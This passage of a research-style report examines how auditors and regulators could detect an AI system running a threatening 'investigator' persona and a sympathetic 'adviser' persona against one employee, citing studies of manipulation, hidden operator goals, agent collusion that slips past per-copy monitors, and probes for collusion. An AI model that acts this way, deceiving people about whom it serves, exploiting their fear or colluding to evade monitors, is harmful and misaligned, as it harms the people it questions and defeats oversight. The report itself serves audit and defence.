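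A "hit" here means that the whole planted-fact test gives a p-value below .01. If 60% of coordinated pairs and 1% of independent pairs produced a hit, there would be 60 hits among the coordinated pairs and 19 among the independent ones. Coordinated pairs would therefore account for 76% of the hits (60 of 79).

| Evidence | Seen in coordinated pairs | Seen in independent pairs | Chance of common control |
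|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 5% |
| Style match | 95% | 40% | 11% |
| Planted-fact hit | 60% | 1% | 76% |
| Both | 57% | 0.4% | 88% |

The style test catches more coordinated pairs than the planted-fact test, but it is far less useful because so many independent pairs also match in style. A test's usefulness depends on the ratio between the two columns. A style match is about 2.4 times as common in coordinated pairs as in independent ones, while a planted-fact hit is 60 times as common.

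The 40% is a guess, set well above the 17% from the survey of businesses because a style test can also confuse related models. With 17%, a style match would raise the chance of common control to 23%, still much less than the 76% after a planted-fact hit. The assumed share of pairs with a common controller matters more. If it were only 1%, a planted-fact hit would raise the chance to just 38%. This is a good reason not to test every pair of chatbots on the market and accuse the owners of any that score a hit.

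A failed planted-fact test would lower the chance from 5% to about 2%. If the rates in the worked example (9 in 20 and 1 in 20) hold for the employee with a single conversation, one use of her detail would raise the chance from 5% to 32%. That justifies caution about what she tells the adviser but is a poor basis for a public accusation.

The 88% also assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent of each other, given whether the personas share a controller. They may not be, for example if a single supplier sold the employer both chatbots. The chatbots could then easily run on the same model and read the same employee records, even if different people decided what each was for. Both clues would have the same innocent explanation, so counting them separately would overstate the evidence for a shared controller.

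### Shared information and shared purpose

Those employee records are the main weakness of the planted-fact test. Suppose the investigator saves a summary of each chat to a case file, and the adviser, which a separate welfare team runs, reads the file before each conversation. The adviser might then mention the parrot to spare the employee from repeating herself. The employee may have good reason to object if nobody told her about the file, but the two personas would still have different controllers and different goals.

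Even a modest number of such arrangements would make a hit weaker evidence of common control. If 15% of independent pairs share a case file, and those pairs produce hits as often as coordinated ones do, hits would occur in nearly 10% of independent pairs instead of 1%. A hit would then raise the chance of common control from 5% to only 24%.

Information can also travel outside the system. Tschantz and colleagues point out that Google might pass information to an advertiser, whose response then changes the adverts a user sees. An experiment would detect this effect but would not show whether the information had stayed inside Google. Similarly, a manager in the shop might read the investigator's report and type a note to the welfare team.

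The auditor therefore also has to look for a shared purpose, by checking whether one persona changes its approach to exploit what the other has achieved. One starting point is a study of groups of AI agents, *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), in which ten agents played a game where their guesses had to add up to a hidden number. The agents could not communicate, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all adjusted in the same way, the total swung between too high and too low, so they needed to adjust differently from one another.

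Riedl compared the real games with shuffled versions, including some that shifted the agents' records in time, which kept each agent's own pattern but broke its alignment with the others. Agents given only the rules of the game were strongly linked over time but did little to complement each other. Complementary behaviour aimed at the goal appeared when the agents also had personas and were told to think about what the others might do. The behaviour of two personas can therefore be correlated just because they are reacting to the same events.

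An auditor could adapt the shuffle to the shop, although nobody appears to have tried it. They would collect the investigator's threats and the adviser's reassurances from 20 runs with the same script, then ask raters how well each reassurance answers each threat. If the adviser uses stock reassurances, they should fit threats from other runs just as well as threats from their own run. If they fit the threats from their own run much better, the adviser is probably responding to what the investigator wrote.

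A more direct test, also a proposal, would use a question on which the employee's interests and the operator's goal conflict. In a random half of the runs, the auditor tells the investigator that she is terrified of the police. In the other half, she says that she is calm and happy to wait. In every run, she then tells the adviser that she took nothing and asks whether she should speak to her union representative before signing a statement.

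An adviser that has read the case file and is on her side might mention her fear, but it should still tell her to wait. If it recommends waiting when she was calm, but when she was frightened it offers to keep the police away if she signs, it is using the fear the investigator discovered to get what the investigator wanted. A shared file would explain how the adviser knew about her fear, but not why it used that fear against her.

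Even this result could have explanations other than a shared controller. A badly designed adviser might try to calm frightened people by ending the matter quickly, so the auditor should repeat the test with a fear that signing would not relieve, such as a fear of being alone in the stockroom. Two companies that each earn a fee for every closed case might also push in the same direction without coordinating. The agents in Riedl's game learned to complement each other without a hidden manager, although they all had the same goal.

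Regulators looking for price-fixing face a similar difficulty. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests applying statistical screens to AI agents' prices, bids and other outcomes to find suspiciously stable patterns. For the shop, an auditor could track how often chats with the adviser end in a signature, and whether that rate rises after the investigator has made a threat. A rise would justify asking for the system's logs, which could show whether one controller had planned it.

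## What can an auditor with access to the system check?

An auditor with complete logs and instructions can see directly whether one controller runs both the investigator and the adviser, which is harder to establish from outside. The auditor can also rerun the system without one of the personas to estimate whether the two persuade people more effectively together than either would alone. Nobody seems to have published such a test on AI personas.

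### Reading the chats together

The obvious way to review a chatbot is to take a sample of conversations and read each one. In the shop, that could clear both personas, because the investigator is stern but polite and the adviser is patient and kind. The strategy becomes visible when the auditor puts both chats, and the actions of the program behind them, in order of time. This record is invented:

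| Time | Where | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5:10 | Investigator's chat | The investigator says a report will go to head office at six |
| 5:14 | Adviser's chat | The adviser calls the investigator heavy-handed and offers help |
| 5:21 | Adviser's chat | The shop worker says she once left the stockroom unlocked on a Thursday |
| 5:22 | Coordinating program | The program adds a line about Thursday to the investigator's prompt |
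| 5:24 | Investigator's chat | The investigator asks who had access on Thursday |
| 5:50 | Adviser's chat | The adviser offers a draft admission |
| 5:52 | Coordinating program | The program files the signed admission as evidence |

The question about Thursday might look like a lucky guess to someone who read only the investigator's chat, and the adviser's chat alone does not show who had set the deadline.

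The auditor should therefore review everything that one person received from every persona, including emails and notifications, along with her replies and what the system did with them. The auditor should also check facts that the chats can't confirm, for example by asking head office whether it was expecting a report at six.

Experiments with groups of AI agents also suggest that single messages reveal little. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated committees in which some agents had secret instructions to steer a vote. In 57% of attempts, none of those agents publicly argued for the chosen option before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman also describe work by Makins and others, who split an attack across several copies of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together. Neither experiment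 involved persuading a person, but a reviewer who reads the shop's chats separately has the same problem.

### The records to request

| Record | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|
| Persona instructions | Each persona's goal, and any order to hide its role or its link to the other persona |
| Coordinating program | How it decides who writes next, and whether it reacts to signs of fear |
| Shared memory | Facts that one persona collected and another used |
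| Handover rules | What brings the adviser in, and what the employee learns about it |
| Measure used in training or tuning | Whether the system earned a higher score for signatures or for accurate accounts |

The instructions matter because a hidden goal is hard to infer from a conversation. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports how 15 language models replied to scripted customer messages, with and without a business goal in the models' instructions. In one case, an airline customer who was very short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

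The researchers then trained programs to judge from the chat whether an operator's goal lay behind a recommendation. When the instructions also told the assistant to hide its goal, the programs' AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. Training on several styles of instruction raised it to 0.84. An auditor who can read the instructions can check them directly for such a goal.

The controller's goal may not appear in the instructions, so the auditor should trace where the signed statement ends up. The auditor should also get the exact text the model received at each turn, because a template would not contain the line about Thursday.

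An operator could hand over incomplete records. To check them, the auditor can rebuild the system from the records and see whether it behaves like the live one. A planted-fact test might also expose a connection that the records leave out. If the two chatbots come from different suppliers, the auditor will need records from both suppliers and from the employer, because each supplier might honestly have no record of the other.

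### The persona-removal test

In a persona-removal test, the auditor runs the same case with and without each persona's distinctive manner. Deleting a persona outright would also cut the number of messages, so a neutral one should take its place. That gives four versions of the system. The disclosure rates here are invented:

| Version | Investigator | Adviser | People who disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
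| Both | Harsh | Kind | 50% |
| Kind only | Neutral | Kind | 30% |
| Harsh only | Harsh | Neutral | 22% |
| Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | 20% |

The effect of the combination is

(both − kind only) − (harsh only − neutral)

The first bracket is the effect of harshness when the adviser is kind, or 50 − 30 = 20 percentage points. The second is its effect when the adviser is neutral, or 22 − 20 = 2 points. The difference, 18 points, is due to the combination. Starting from the 20% who disclose something with neither, harshness alone adds 2 points and kindness alone adds 10, so the figure with both would be 32% if the effects simply added up, but it is 50%.

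Jiang and colleagues used a formula of the same form to test whether a business goal made assistants exploit customers' weaknesses. Across nine open models, the goal raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 points more for customers who said money was extremely tight than for those who said it was not an issue. It raised the rate by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones.

An estimate built from four rates needs many runs. With *n* runs of each version, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

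1.96 × √(Σ p(1 − p) / n)

where the sum covers the four rates. With 100 runs of each version, the 18 points could plausibly be anything from about 1 to 35. With 1,000 runs of each, the range narrows to between 12.5 and 23.5.

A large combined effect does not prove manipulation, because people have more reason to confide in any adviser, including a good lawyer, when someone has accused them of something. The auditor still needs the records to find out whether the threat was genuine and where the disclosures went.

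A result of zero doesn't show that the system is harmless either. Suppose 50% of people disclosed something to a kind adviser and 20% to a neutral one, whether or not the investigator was harsh. The formula would give zero, even though a deceptive adviser was getting many more people to disclose things by being kind. The auditor should therefore look at all four rates as well as the final figure.

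### What current manipulation evaluations cover

The largest recent evaluation is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden aim of moving them towards one option. One version of its instructions told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, while another gave it only the aim and told it not to deceive. A control group instead read cards that favoured one side.

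In the investment task, some people initially put most of their imaginary money in the fund that the AI or the cards argued against. Of these people, 65% switched after talking with the AI under the manipulative instructions, 62% after talking with it under the other instructions, and 35% after reading the cards. For supplements, the figures were 55%, 41% and 46%, so a result from one topic may not apply to another.

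Using more manipulative tactics often made no difference to the outcome. In the policy chats, such tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for them and 8.8% when they did not, yet people changed their minds about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion, though this doesn't show that they caused it. If people stop trusting a chatbot that frightens them, tests of a single persona could understate the effect of fear when a second persona makes the request.

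Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied hidden incentives in everyday advice. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o about matters such as loneliness, privacy or whether to start investing. Some of the assistants had a harmful incentive, such as encouraging unnecessary spending, and others had a benign one or none. People rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The researchers also ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion on the conversations. Only one resulting measure, a rating of overall persuasiveness, correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was just 0.14. An auditor therefore can't judge how much a persona influenced people by counting suspicious phrases.

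Jiang and colleagues used scripted customers, so they could not test whether anyone would follow the advice, but they could easily compare models. Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the operator's goal. Among the nine open models, the share of replies that pushed the option rose from 13.9% without a goal to 54.1% with one. GPT-6.1-sol pushed it in at most 2.1% of replies. An auditor should therefore test the shop's system with the model it actually runs, and repeat the audit if the operator changes models.

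*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) reported how well AI agents can influence each other. In three of its five settings, one agent asked a second to approve something the second had grounds to reject, such as code with a security flaw. Instructing the first agent to deceive raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points, instructing it to persuade raised the rate by 19, and instructing it to coerce raised the rate by 6. Part of each increase may come from the study's design, because the second agent didn't get several chances to approve unless the first was trying to influence it.

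The results on coercion are the most relevant to the contrast tactic. Of 943 approvals that followed a threat, 99.7% came either in the second agent's first reply or after the first agent had also argued its case. The second agent never gave the threat as a reason in its approval messages. Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments alone may have persuaded it, or that they may have let it yield without appearing to back down. A kind persona could let a frightened person yield in the same way, but in these experiments a single agent made both the threat and the argument, and its target was another AI.

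None of these four evaluations tests several personas talking to one human. Extending them to that case would require a better way to score conversations. Akbulut and colleagues used an AI judge to count manipulative tactics. It was right about 95% of the time on clear cases but only 57% on a harder set. In the shop, nearly every message might be a hard case, because its effect depends on what the other persona has just written, so people should read at least a sample of the combined records.

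### Can simulated users stand in for people?

An auditor can have an AI model play an employee and run it through the shop's system thousands of times without harming anyone. The auditor can also decide beforehand which simulated employees took something, and then count the false admissions.

But simulated conversations can exaggerate the problem. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced people with simulated participants, manipulative tactics appeared in 64.5% of replies with explicit instructions and 22.3% without them. Both rates were more than twice those for real people, although explicit instructions produced the higher rate with both real and simulated participants. If a simulation doubled every disclosure rate in the persona-removal test, it would also double the combined effect.

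Those figures describe how the manipulative AI behaved. Shen and colleagues provide some evidence on whether a simulated employee would respond as a person does. They gave four models the transcript of each conversation and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the final one. The correlation between predicted and actual change was between 0.38 and 0.46, so the predictions accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation. Two of the models also overestimated the average change by more than half, while GPT-4o underestimated it. The employer can therefore use simulated users to find which versions of a system need a closer look, but not to predict how many staff would sign.

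#### Testing on people

Running the test on employees who don't know about it would expose them to the harm the audit is meant to prevent. Volunteers are a better choice, but the test won't work if they know everything about it in advance.

Both human studies deceived participants, with approval from a review board. Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds, supplements and charities, then explained the deception in a video and used a quiz to check that participants had understood it. Shen and colleagues excluded threats and other extreme content, and told participants afterwards what the assistant's hidden incentive had been. They acknowledge that avoiding serious stakes may have led them to underestimate the effects. Auditing the contrast tactic is more awkward, because a test without any threat would leave out half of the tactic. The threat would have to be mild, as it would in the human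 experiment, which nobody has yet run.

The auditor can also use logs of past cases. For instance, if a technical fault sometimes stopped the investigator's message from arriving, the auditor could compare those cases with the rest. But the logs may include details of employees' debts and illnesses, and their remarks about colleagues. The auditor should remove names where possible and not give the employer a second chance to read what people told the adviser.

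### Looking inside the model

Some methods examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes and generates text. An auditor usually needs the model itself to do this, and an operator that rents access to a model over the internet may be unable to provide it.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer the same 240 questions as each of 275 characters. They averaged the activations for each character and found that a few dimensions captured most of the differences between characters. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), four dimensions were enough to explain 70% of the variation in one model, while another model needed 19. The most important dimension separated the models' usual assistant manner from characters such as ghosts and bards. In one model, another dimension seemed to run from empathetic characters,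 such as caregivers and counsellors, to blunt ones, such as spies and saboteurs, though the researchers put a question mark beside that label.

The shop's two personas might fall near opposite ends of such a scale. That would confirm they play contrasting roles, which their instructions already make clear, but it would not show common control.

These measurements may be more useful for spotting when a persona departs from its instructions. Lu and colleagues found that models tended to drift away from their usual manner when users were emotionally vulnerable, and sometimes began to behave harmfully. If the adviser drifted this way with frightened employees, the auditor could read those transcripts first.

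A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, can be used to look for collusion. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) used probes to separate colluding agents from honest ones, mainly in groups of four with two colluders. It acknowledges that the probes might be responding to features of the prompts. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that received the same secret instruction but refused to follow it. The published method could not tell the colluders from the refusers (AUC 0.46). An improved probe separated them perfectly, but its AUC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the text. It had mostly detected the instruction itself, which an auditor with access to the prompts can see without a probe.

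Probes could add more when the prompts contain no instruction for an auditor to read. In another test, Mohsin and Rahman trained the colluding goal into the model and left it out of the prompts, and their probes still identified those agents with an AUC of 0.995. This is encouraging, but the researchers had deliberately trained in one particular goal, and the probes may have picked up other traces of the training. In the shop, the plan might exist only in the ordinary program that links the chats, and the model's activations would then contain no plan to find.

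### What collusion audits add

Auditors who look for collusion between agents examine results as well as messages. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents shared tasks, such as arranging hospital transfers or dividing up software work. They then opened a private channel between two of the agents and compared the outcome with that of a control group that had only a public channel. An AI judge scored the messages for signs of collusion, and the researchers separately calculated whether the pair did better than the other agents.

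With ordinary instructions, the private channel gave the pair a greater advantage in 11 of the 19 models tested. Chance would produce about half, so this is weak evidence that secrecy alone leads agents to collude. When the instructions told the pair to favour themselves, the channel increased their advantage in 15 of the 19. Some agents planned to collude in their messages but then acted normally, while others gained an advantage without sending suspicious messages.

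The method requires the auditor to know already which agents might be working together. That is a serious limit in a large system but not in the shop, where the auditor suspects two particular personas. Two parts of the method would work well in the shop.

The auditor could cut the connection between the chats and rerun the case. If people then disclosed less to the investigator, information from the adviser had probably helped it get the earlier disclosures. Nakamura and colleagues warn that a private channel also gives agents more room to communicate, so secrecy may not explain all of its effect. To allow for this, the auditor could replace the shared notes with irrelevant ones of the same length.

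The auditor could also compare the adviser with one instructed to serve only the employee. Suppose simulated employees agreed to pay an average of £200 with the loyal version's advice and £390 with the shop's adviser. The £190 difference would measure how much the adviser's divided loyalty costs them, even if every message it sent was courteous.

### Could training produce the tactic without anyone planning it?

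An operator might tune the system only for conversions, meaning cases in which the person does what the operator wants, without ever asking for threats or sympathy. The invented rates from the persona-removal test show how this could lead to the contrast tactic.

Suppose a tuning program starts with a neutral investigator, a neutral adviser and a disclosure rate of 20%. It tries small changes in tone and keeps whichever one raises the rate most. Making only the investigator harsher raises the rate to 22%, while making only the adviser kinder raises it to 30%, so the program keeps the kinder adviser. In the next round, it makes the investigator harsher too, and the rate rises to 50%. The program has arrived at "good cop, bad cop" in two steps without anyone having to think of it.

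This happens because one score covers both personas, so the investigator's harshness is rewarded through what people later tell the adviser. If the operator scored the investigator only on whether its statements matched the stock records, being harsh would not raise its score. The scoring rule is therefore one of the most important records for an auditor to request.

Some evidence suggests that training can have such effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), models earned lower rewards for hedging and deflecting when simulated users wanted encouragement. A score based on signatures could similarly penalise an adviser for telling the shop worker to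 wait and speak to her union. Jiang and colleagues also cite research by Williams and others, in which models trained on users' feedback learned to target the people easiest to manipulate.

The closest evidence for a sequence of tones that no one wrote comes from a study of bargaining. *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave an AI buyer random sequences of seven emotions and had it haggle with an AI seller. A program scored each sequence on whether the two reached a deal, how much the buyer saved and how quickly they finished. It then combined and altered the best sequences over many rounds. Buyers using the resulting sequences did better than buyers with one fixed emotion or none.

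So an automated search can find a profitable pattern of emotions that no person wrote. But the researchers chose to vary emotion, a single agent displayed all the emotions, and its opponent was an AI. Literature searches have found no study that trained two personas together against one person, so a contrast tactic could plausibly arise this way, but this has not been demonstrated.

An auditor could check for it in a particular system by running the persona-removal test on a version from before the tuning and one from after, if the operator keeps old versions. If the combined effect had grown from 3 points to 18 while the written instructions stayed the same, the tuning would be the likely cause.

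## What do existing rules forbid, and what do they miss?

No major rule in the European Union or the United States clearly requires an AI system to tell someone that it is playing both the person who threatens her and the person who offers to help. The EU bans manipulative AI only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely. It also requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI, but that wouldn't tell the shop worker that one system is behind both personas. American rules on bots mostly protect shoppers and voters, and the strictest standards for questioning people apply to soldiers and police. The rules an auditor can use therefore depend on where the shop is and who runs the system.

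### The EU's ban on manipulation

The European Union amended the AI Act, its main law on AI, in the summer of 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendments postponed duties for "high-risk" systems but rolled back nothing already in force. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, warns that "the AI Act was delayed" is a misleading summary. The ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) keeps its old wording in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

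The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, and an auditor would have to show that all four are met.

| Condition | The shop worker's case |
|---|---|
| Someone markets the AI system, puts it into service or uses it | Met, because her employer uses it |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably met, because the adviser pretends to be on her side |
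| The techniques aim to distort her behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision | Probably met if she would have refused to sign had she known who ran the adviser |
| The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Depends on what she loses |

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm. The persona-removal test could provide part of the evidence for this link. If people sign far more often with both personas than with neutral ones, the employer can't easily argue that they would have signed anyway.

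The Commission also warns that combining manipulation with deception can leave people less likely to question what they hear, because the manipulation has already worked on their emotions. This is the closest the guidelines come to the contrast tactic, but they don't discuss paired personas. The Act bans the use of "an AI system" that manipulates, so an employer who bought the investigator from one company and the adviser from another might argue that these are two systems and that neither is manipulative alone. A court would have to decide whether two linked products count as one system.

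The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The European Commission says it can cover a system that learns to deceive because deception improves its performance, which might happen if an operator tuned the shop's personas to get more signatures. The operator has a defence if the behaviour was incidental and the operator had taken appropriate steps to prevent harm.

#### How much harm is enough?

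Harm is the hardest condition to apply. It can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and the Commission's factors include how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and how many people it affects. Losing a job over a false admission of theft would probably qualify, but embarrassment over a remark about a colleague's discounts probably wouldn't, even if the adviser obtained the remark dishonestly.

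The £390 settlement falls between the two. One such payment might look minor, but if the employer sent the same personas to 200 people, the scale would count towards significance. The auditor should therefore add up the losses across all staff and also examine the worst case. The Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly, partly because fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

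If the shop worker told the adviser about her debts, a second ban might apply. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The European Commission says over-indebtedness may count but loneliness does not, since anyone can be lonely. The auditor would still have to show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but would not have to show that the worker's ability to make an informed decision was impaired.

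The Act also bans AI that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. It defines emotion recognition in terms of biometric data, such as a face or voice, so the ban probably doesn't stop the adviser from responding to signs of fear if it only reads typed messages. A telephone version that judged fear from her voice would be much riskier for the employer.

### The EU's duty to disclose AI

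Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. *AI Act, scattano gli obblighi di trasparenza* (Feleppa, 2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking Article 50 at €15 million. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the notice that a chatbot is AI must come by the first interaction, and calling the chatbot an "assistant" is too vague. The system will probably have to repeat the notice in riskier settings, such as complaints handling or conversations with distressed people.

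Labelling each chat "AI" could satisfy all these requirements. The shop worker would learn that neither sender was human, but she could still believe that one served head office and the other her.

The European Commission's guidelines go further for AI agents. They say agents must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act, including when they work within a larger group of agents. If this applies to the shop's personas, both would have to name the employer, which would undo much of the adviser's deception. But the employee still wouldn't learn that one system writes both sets of messages, or that the investigator receives what she tells the adviser. She might still expect the adviser to keep a confidence, as people expect of some human resources departments, which also work for the employer. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret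 the Act authoritatively.

No notice is required when it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI. The Commission's examples include an internal assistant, for instance in human resources or compliance, for trained staff who know they are using AI. The shop's employer might rely on that example, but the argument would be weak for an "investigator" with a human name, because the Commission limits the exception to cases where there is almost no doubt that the system is an AI.

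The other exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crimes. The Commission gives an AI undercover agent as an example. Police with that authority could therefore run both personas without telling a suspect that either was AI, subject to safeguards and the usual rules on evidence. A shop that suspects theft does not gain this authority. The exception removes only the duty to disclose, and the ban on manipulation has no similar exception for police.

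Article 50 also puts the duty on the provider, though the employer may make the important decision. For example, a manager could link the records of two suppliers' properly labelled chatbots without either supplier knowing. This part of Article 50 does not require the employer to tell staff about the link, unless the employer has changed the products enough to become a provider itself.

Data protection law, which the AI Act leaves in force, may fill some of that gap. An employer that collects personal information generally has to tell people what it will be used for. If the adviser's notes will be used in a theft investigation, a privacy notice that mentions only "staff wellbeing" looks inadequate. An auditor should compare the notice with where the notes actually go.

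The shop's system may count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate staff. The employer would then have to tell workers and their representatives about it in advance, and the system would have to keep logs. *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports a 16-month delay for this group of duties, from August 2026 to December 2027.

### American rules on bots and deception

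California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead someone into thinking it is human in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. Clearly disclosing that it is a bot is enough to comply. The shop worker is neither buying nor voting, so the law wouldn't protect her even if both personas claimed to be human. A 2025 law in Maine similarly protects consumers who might mistake a chatbot for a person.

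The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer law, has a more flexible power to act against deceptive practices in commerce. It treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. Leaving out an important fact can be enough. Fenwick's *FTC Outlines Five Don’ts for AI Chatbots*, a law firm's summary of the agency's guidance, says companies are responsible for making sure a chatbot's output is not misleading.

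This standard fits the sales chatbot that pretends to argue with its manager, or the debt collector whose "hardship adviser" secretly serves the enforcement officer, because a customer could reasonably say she would have decided differently had she known. The standard fits the shop less well, because an employer questioning its own staff is not selling them anything.

The FTC also has a rule against impersonating governments and businesses or falsely claiming a connection with them. It might apply if the adviser claimed to come from a real union or charity. The rule is much harder to apply to a "staff adviser" that does belong to the employer and lies only about whose side it is on.

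An older labour rule may be more useful to her. Unionised employees at private American companies can ask for a representative at an interview they reasonably expect to lead to discipline. It is unclear how the rule would work when a chatbot opens the interview without warning, but an auditor can at least check whether the system stops when an employee asks for a representative.

### Standards for human questioners

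The US Army's intelligence manual allows the good-cop, bad-cop routine, which it calls "Mutt and Jeff", only if both interrogators can play their roles convincingly and a colonel or an officer of equal rank approves it. Neither interrogator may use violence or threats, including threats to take away the prisoner's legal protections. Congress has bound the military and the CIA to the manual's methods.

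The shop's system would break these conditions because the investigator's deadline is a threat. It may also have lacked senior approval. An operator can create a second persona by writing a paragraph of text, so the approval step may be worth copying. A named manager would have to authorise any pairing of an accusing persona with a helping one, and would be accountable for the result.

The manual doesn't require interrogators to be honest about whom they serve. With similar approval, they may even pretend to come from another country. But they may not pose as medical staff, clergy, journalists or members of the Red Cross. Prisoners and soldiers need to be able to trust people in these roles. Employers could similarly forbid any investigative system to pose as a welfare officer or union representative.

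The Méndez Principles, which an international group of experts completed in 2021, are stricter. Named after Juan Méndez, a former UN investigator on torture, they reject coercive and manipulative questioning in favour of interviews based on rapport. Interviewers should explain a person's rights and the reasons for the interview, respect the presumption of innocence, and keep a full record. The principles are written for public authorities and are not a treaty, so the shop worker couldn't sue under them. They still give an auditor a clear standard, which the adviser fails by hiding the purpose of the interview.

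American police, by contrast, may often lie to adult suspects. In 1969 the Supreme Court upheld the use of a man's confession after police had falsely told him that his companion had confessed. Since 2021, several states have restricted such tactics with minors. Illinois courts presume that a confession is inadmissible if police knowingly deceived someone under 18 during questioning in custody, though prosecutors can try to rebut this. The law's definition of deception covers false facts about evidence and unauthorised statements about leniency, so it might not cover an officer who only pretended to be on the child's side.

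California's law comes closer to covering the contrast tactic. It forbids police to use threats, deception or psychologically manipulative tactics when questioning minors in custody, and it names maximization and minimization among those tactics. Police therefore couldn't lawfully use either of the shop's personas to question a 17-year-old in custody, but neither law gives the same protection to a 17-year-old shop assistant answering her employer's app.

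### What could close the gap?

The most direct remedy is to disclose when the same party controls several personas. A useful notice would tell the shop worker whom the persona acts for, which other personas that party is using to contact her about the same matter, and who receives what she writes. It would need to appear before she answers anything, and again when a new persona joins. The duty to disclose should fall on whoever links the personas, since a supplier may not know about the link. An auditor could check the notice against the records, or use a planted-fact test to look for information passing between chats that the notice describes as separate.

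Lee and Lee propose several other measures, based on their experiment with groups of agents. They suggest labels for shared tools, memory and sources, and a short record of why an agent changed its position. They also want "firewalls" that stop agents from changing their beliefs just because other agents disagree, and extra steps that slow users down when agreement forms quickly. They worry about what they call trust laundering, in which people believe a claim because several agents repeat it.

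These ideas need some adapting for the shop. A shared-memory label would warn her that the investigator might learn about the unlocked stockroom, but it might not reveal a shared goal, because an operator could keep the memories separate and still direct both personas to get her signature. Lee and Lee's firewall concerns what agents believe, so the shop would need a different one to stop private remarks reaching the investigator. A forced pause before signing could help directly, because the six o'clock deadline leaves her no time to ask anyone else. Lee and Lee accept that such pauses add work for users and should depend on the stakes.

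A ban on false claims of independence would be narrower. A persona could not claim or imply that it was separate from another persona, or on the user's side, when the controller behind both was directing it against the user. Honest products would need no extra labels. Implied claims would be harder to handle, because an adviser can suggest independence without claiming it, for example by calling the investigator heavy-handed. The FTC's approach to misleading omissions offers a model for such cases. Auditors could also ask the adviser in many test runs whether it works with the investigator, and count the false denials.

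Recording all the personas together would make any of these rules easier to enforce. Text chats already leave a record, so most of the extra work is combining them and adding what the coordinating program did. The employee should receive a copy automatically; otherwise the employer would hold the only evidence against itself. A tribunal could then see the threat and the offer of help side by side, though the record wouldn't stop her from signing at ten to six.

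### Do people act on labels?

Labels can greatly change behaviour. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied more than 6,200 customers who received sales calls. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as well as skilled human workers, but telling customers at the start that they were talking to a chatbot cut purchases by almost 80%.

Other labels have little effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much the message changed people's opinions.

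The two results are compatible because a reader can judge a policy argument without caring who wrote it, while a customer on the phone can hang up as soon as she dislikes the caller. The shop worker's decision depends heavily on who is speaking, which is a reason to expect that a notice saying two speakers share a controller would matter. However, both experiments tested labels about whether the speaker was AI, not notices about shared control.

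Research on conflicts of interest addresses that question more directly, but the results are less encouraging. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which advisers gained if people followed their advice. When advisers disclosed this, people trusted the advice less but could feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing now meant letting the adviser down. People felt less pressure when the disclosure came from someone else, when they could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later.

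People may feel less obliged to please a chatbot than a human adviser, so the effect might be weaker in the shop. It still suggests some easy precautions. The app could show the notice in a frame separate from the adviser's messages, because a kind adviser might seem admirably frank if it announced its own conflict of interest. The employee could also have several days to withdraw a statement.

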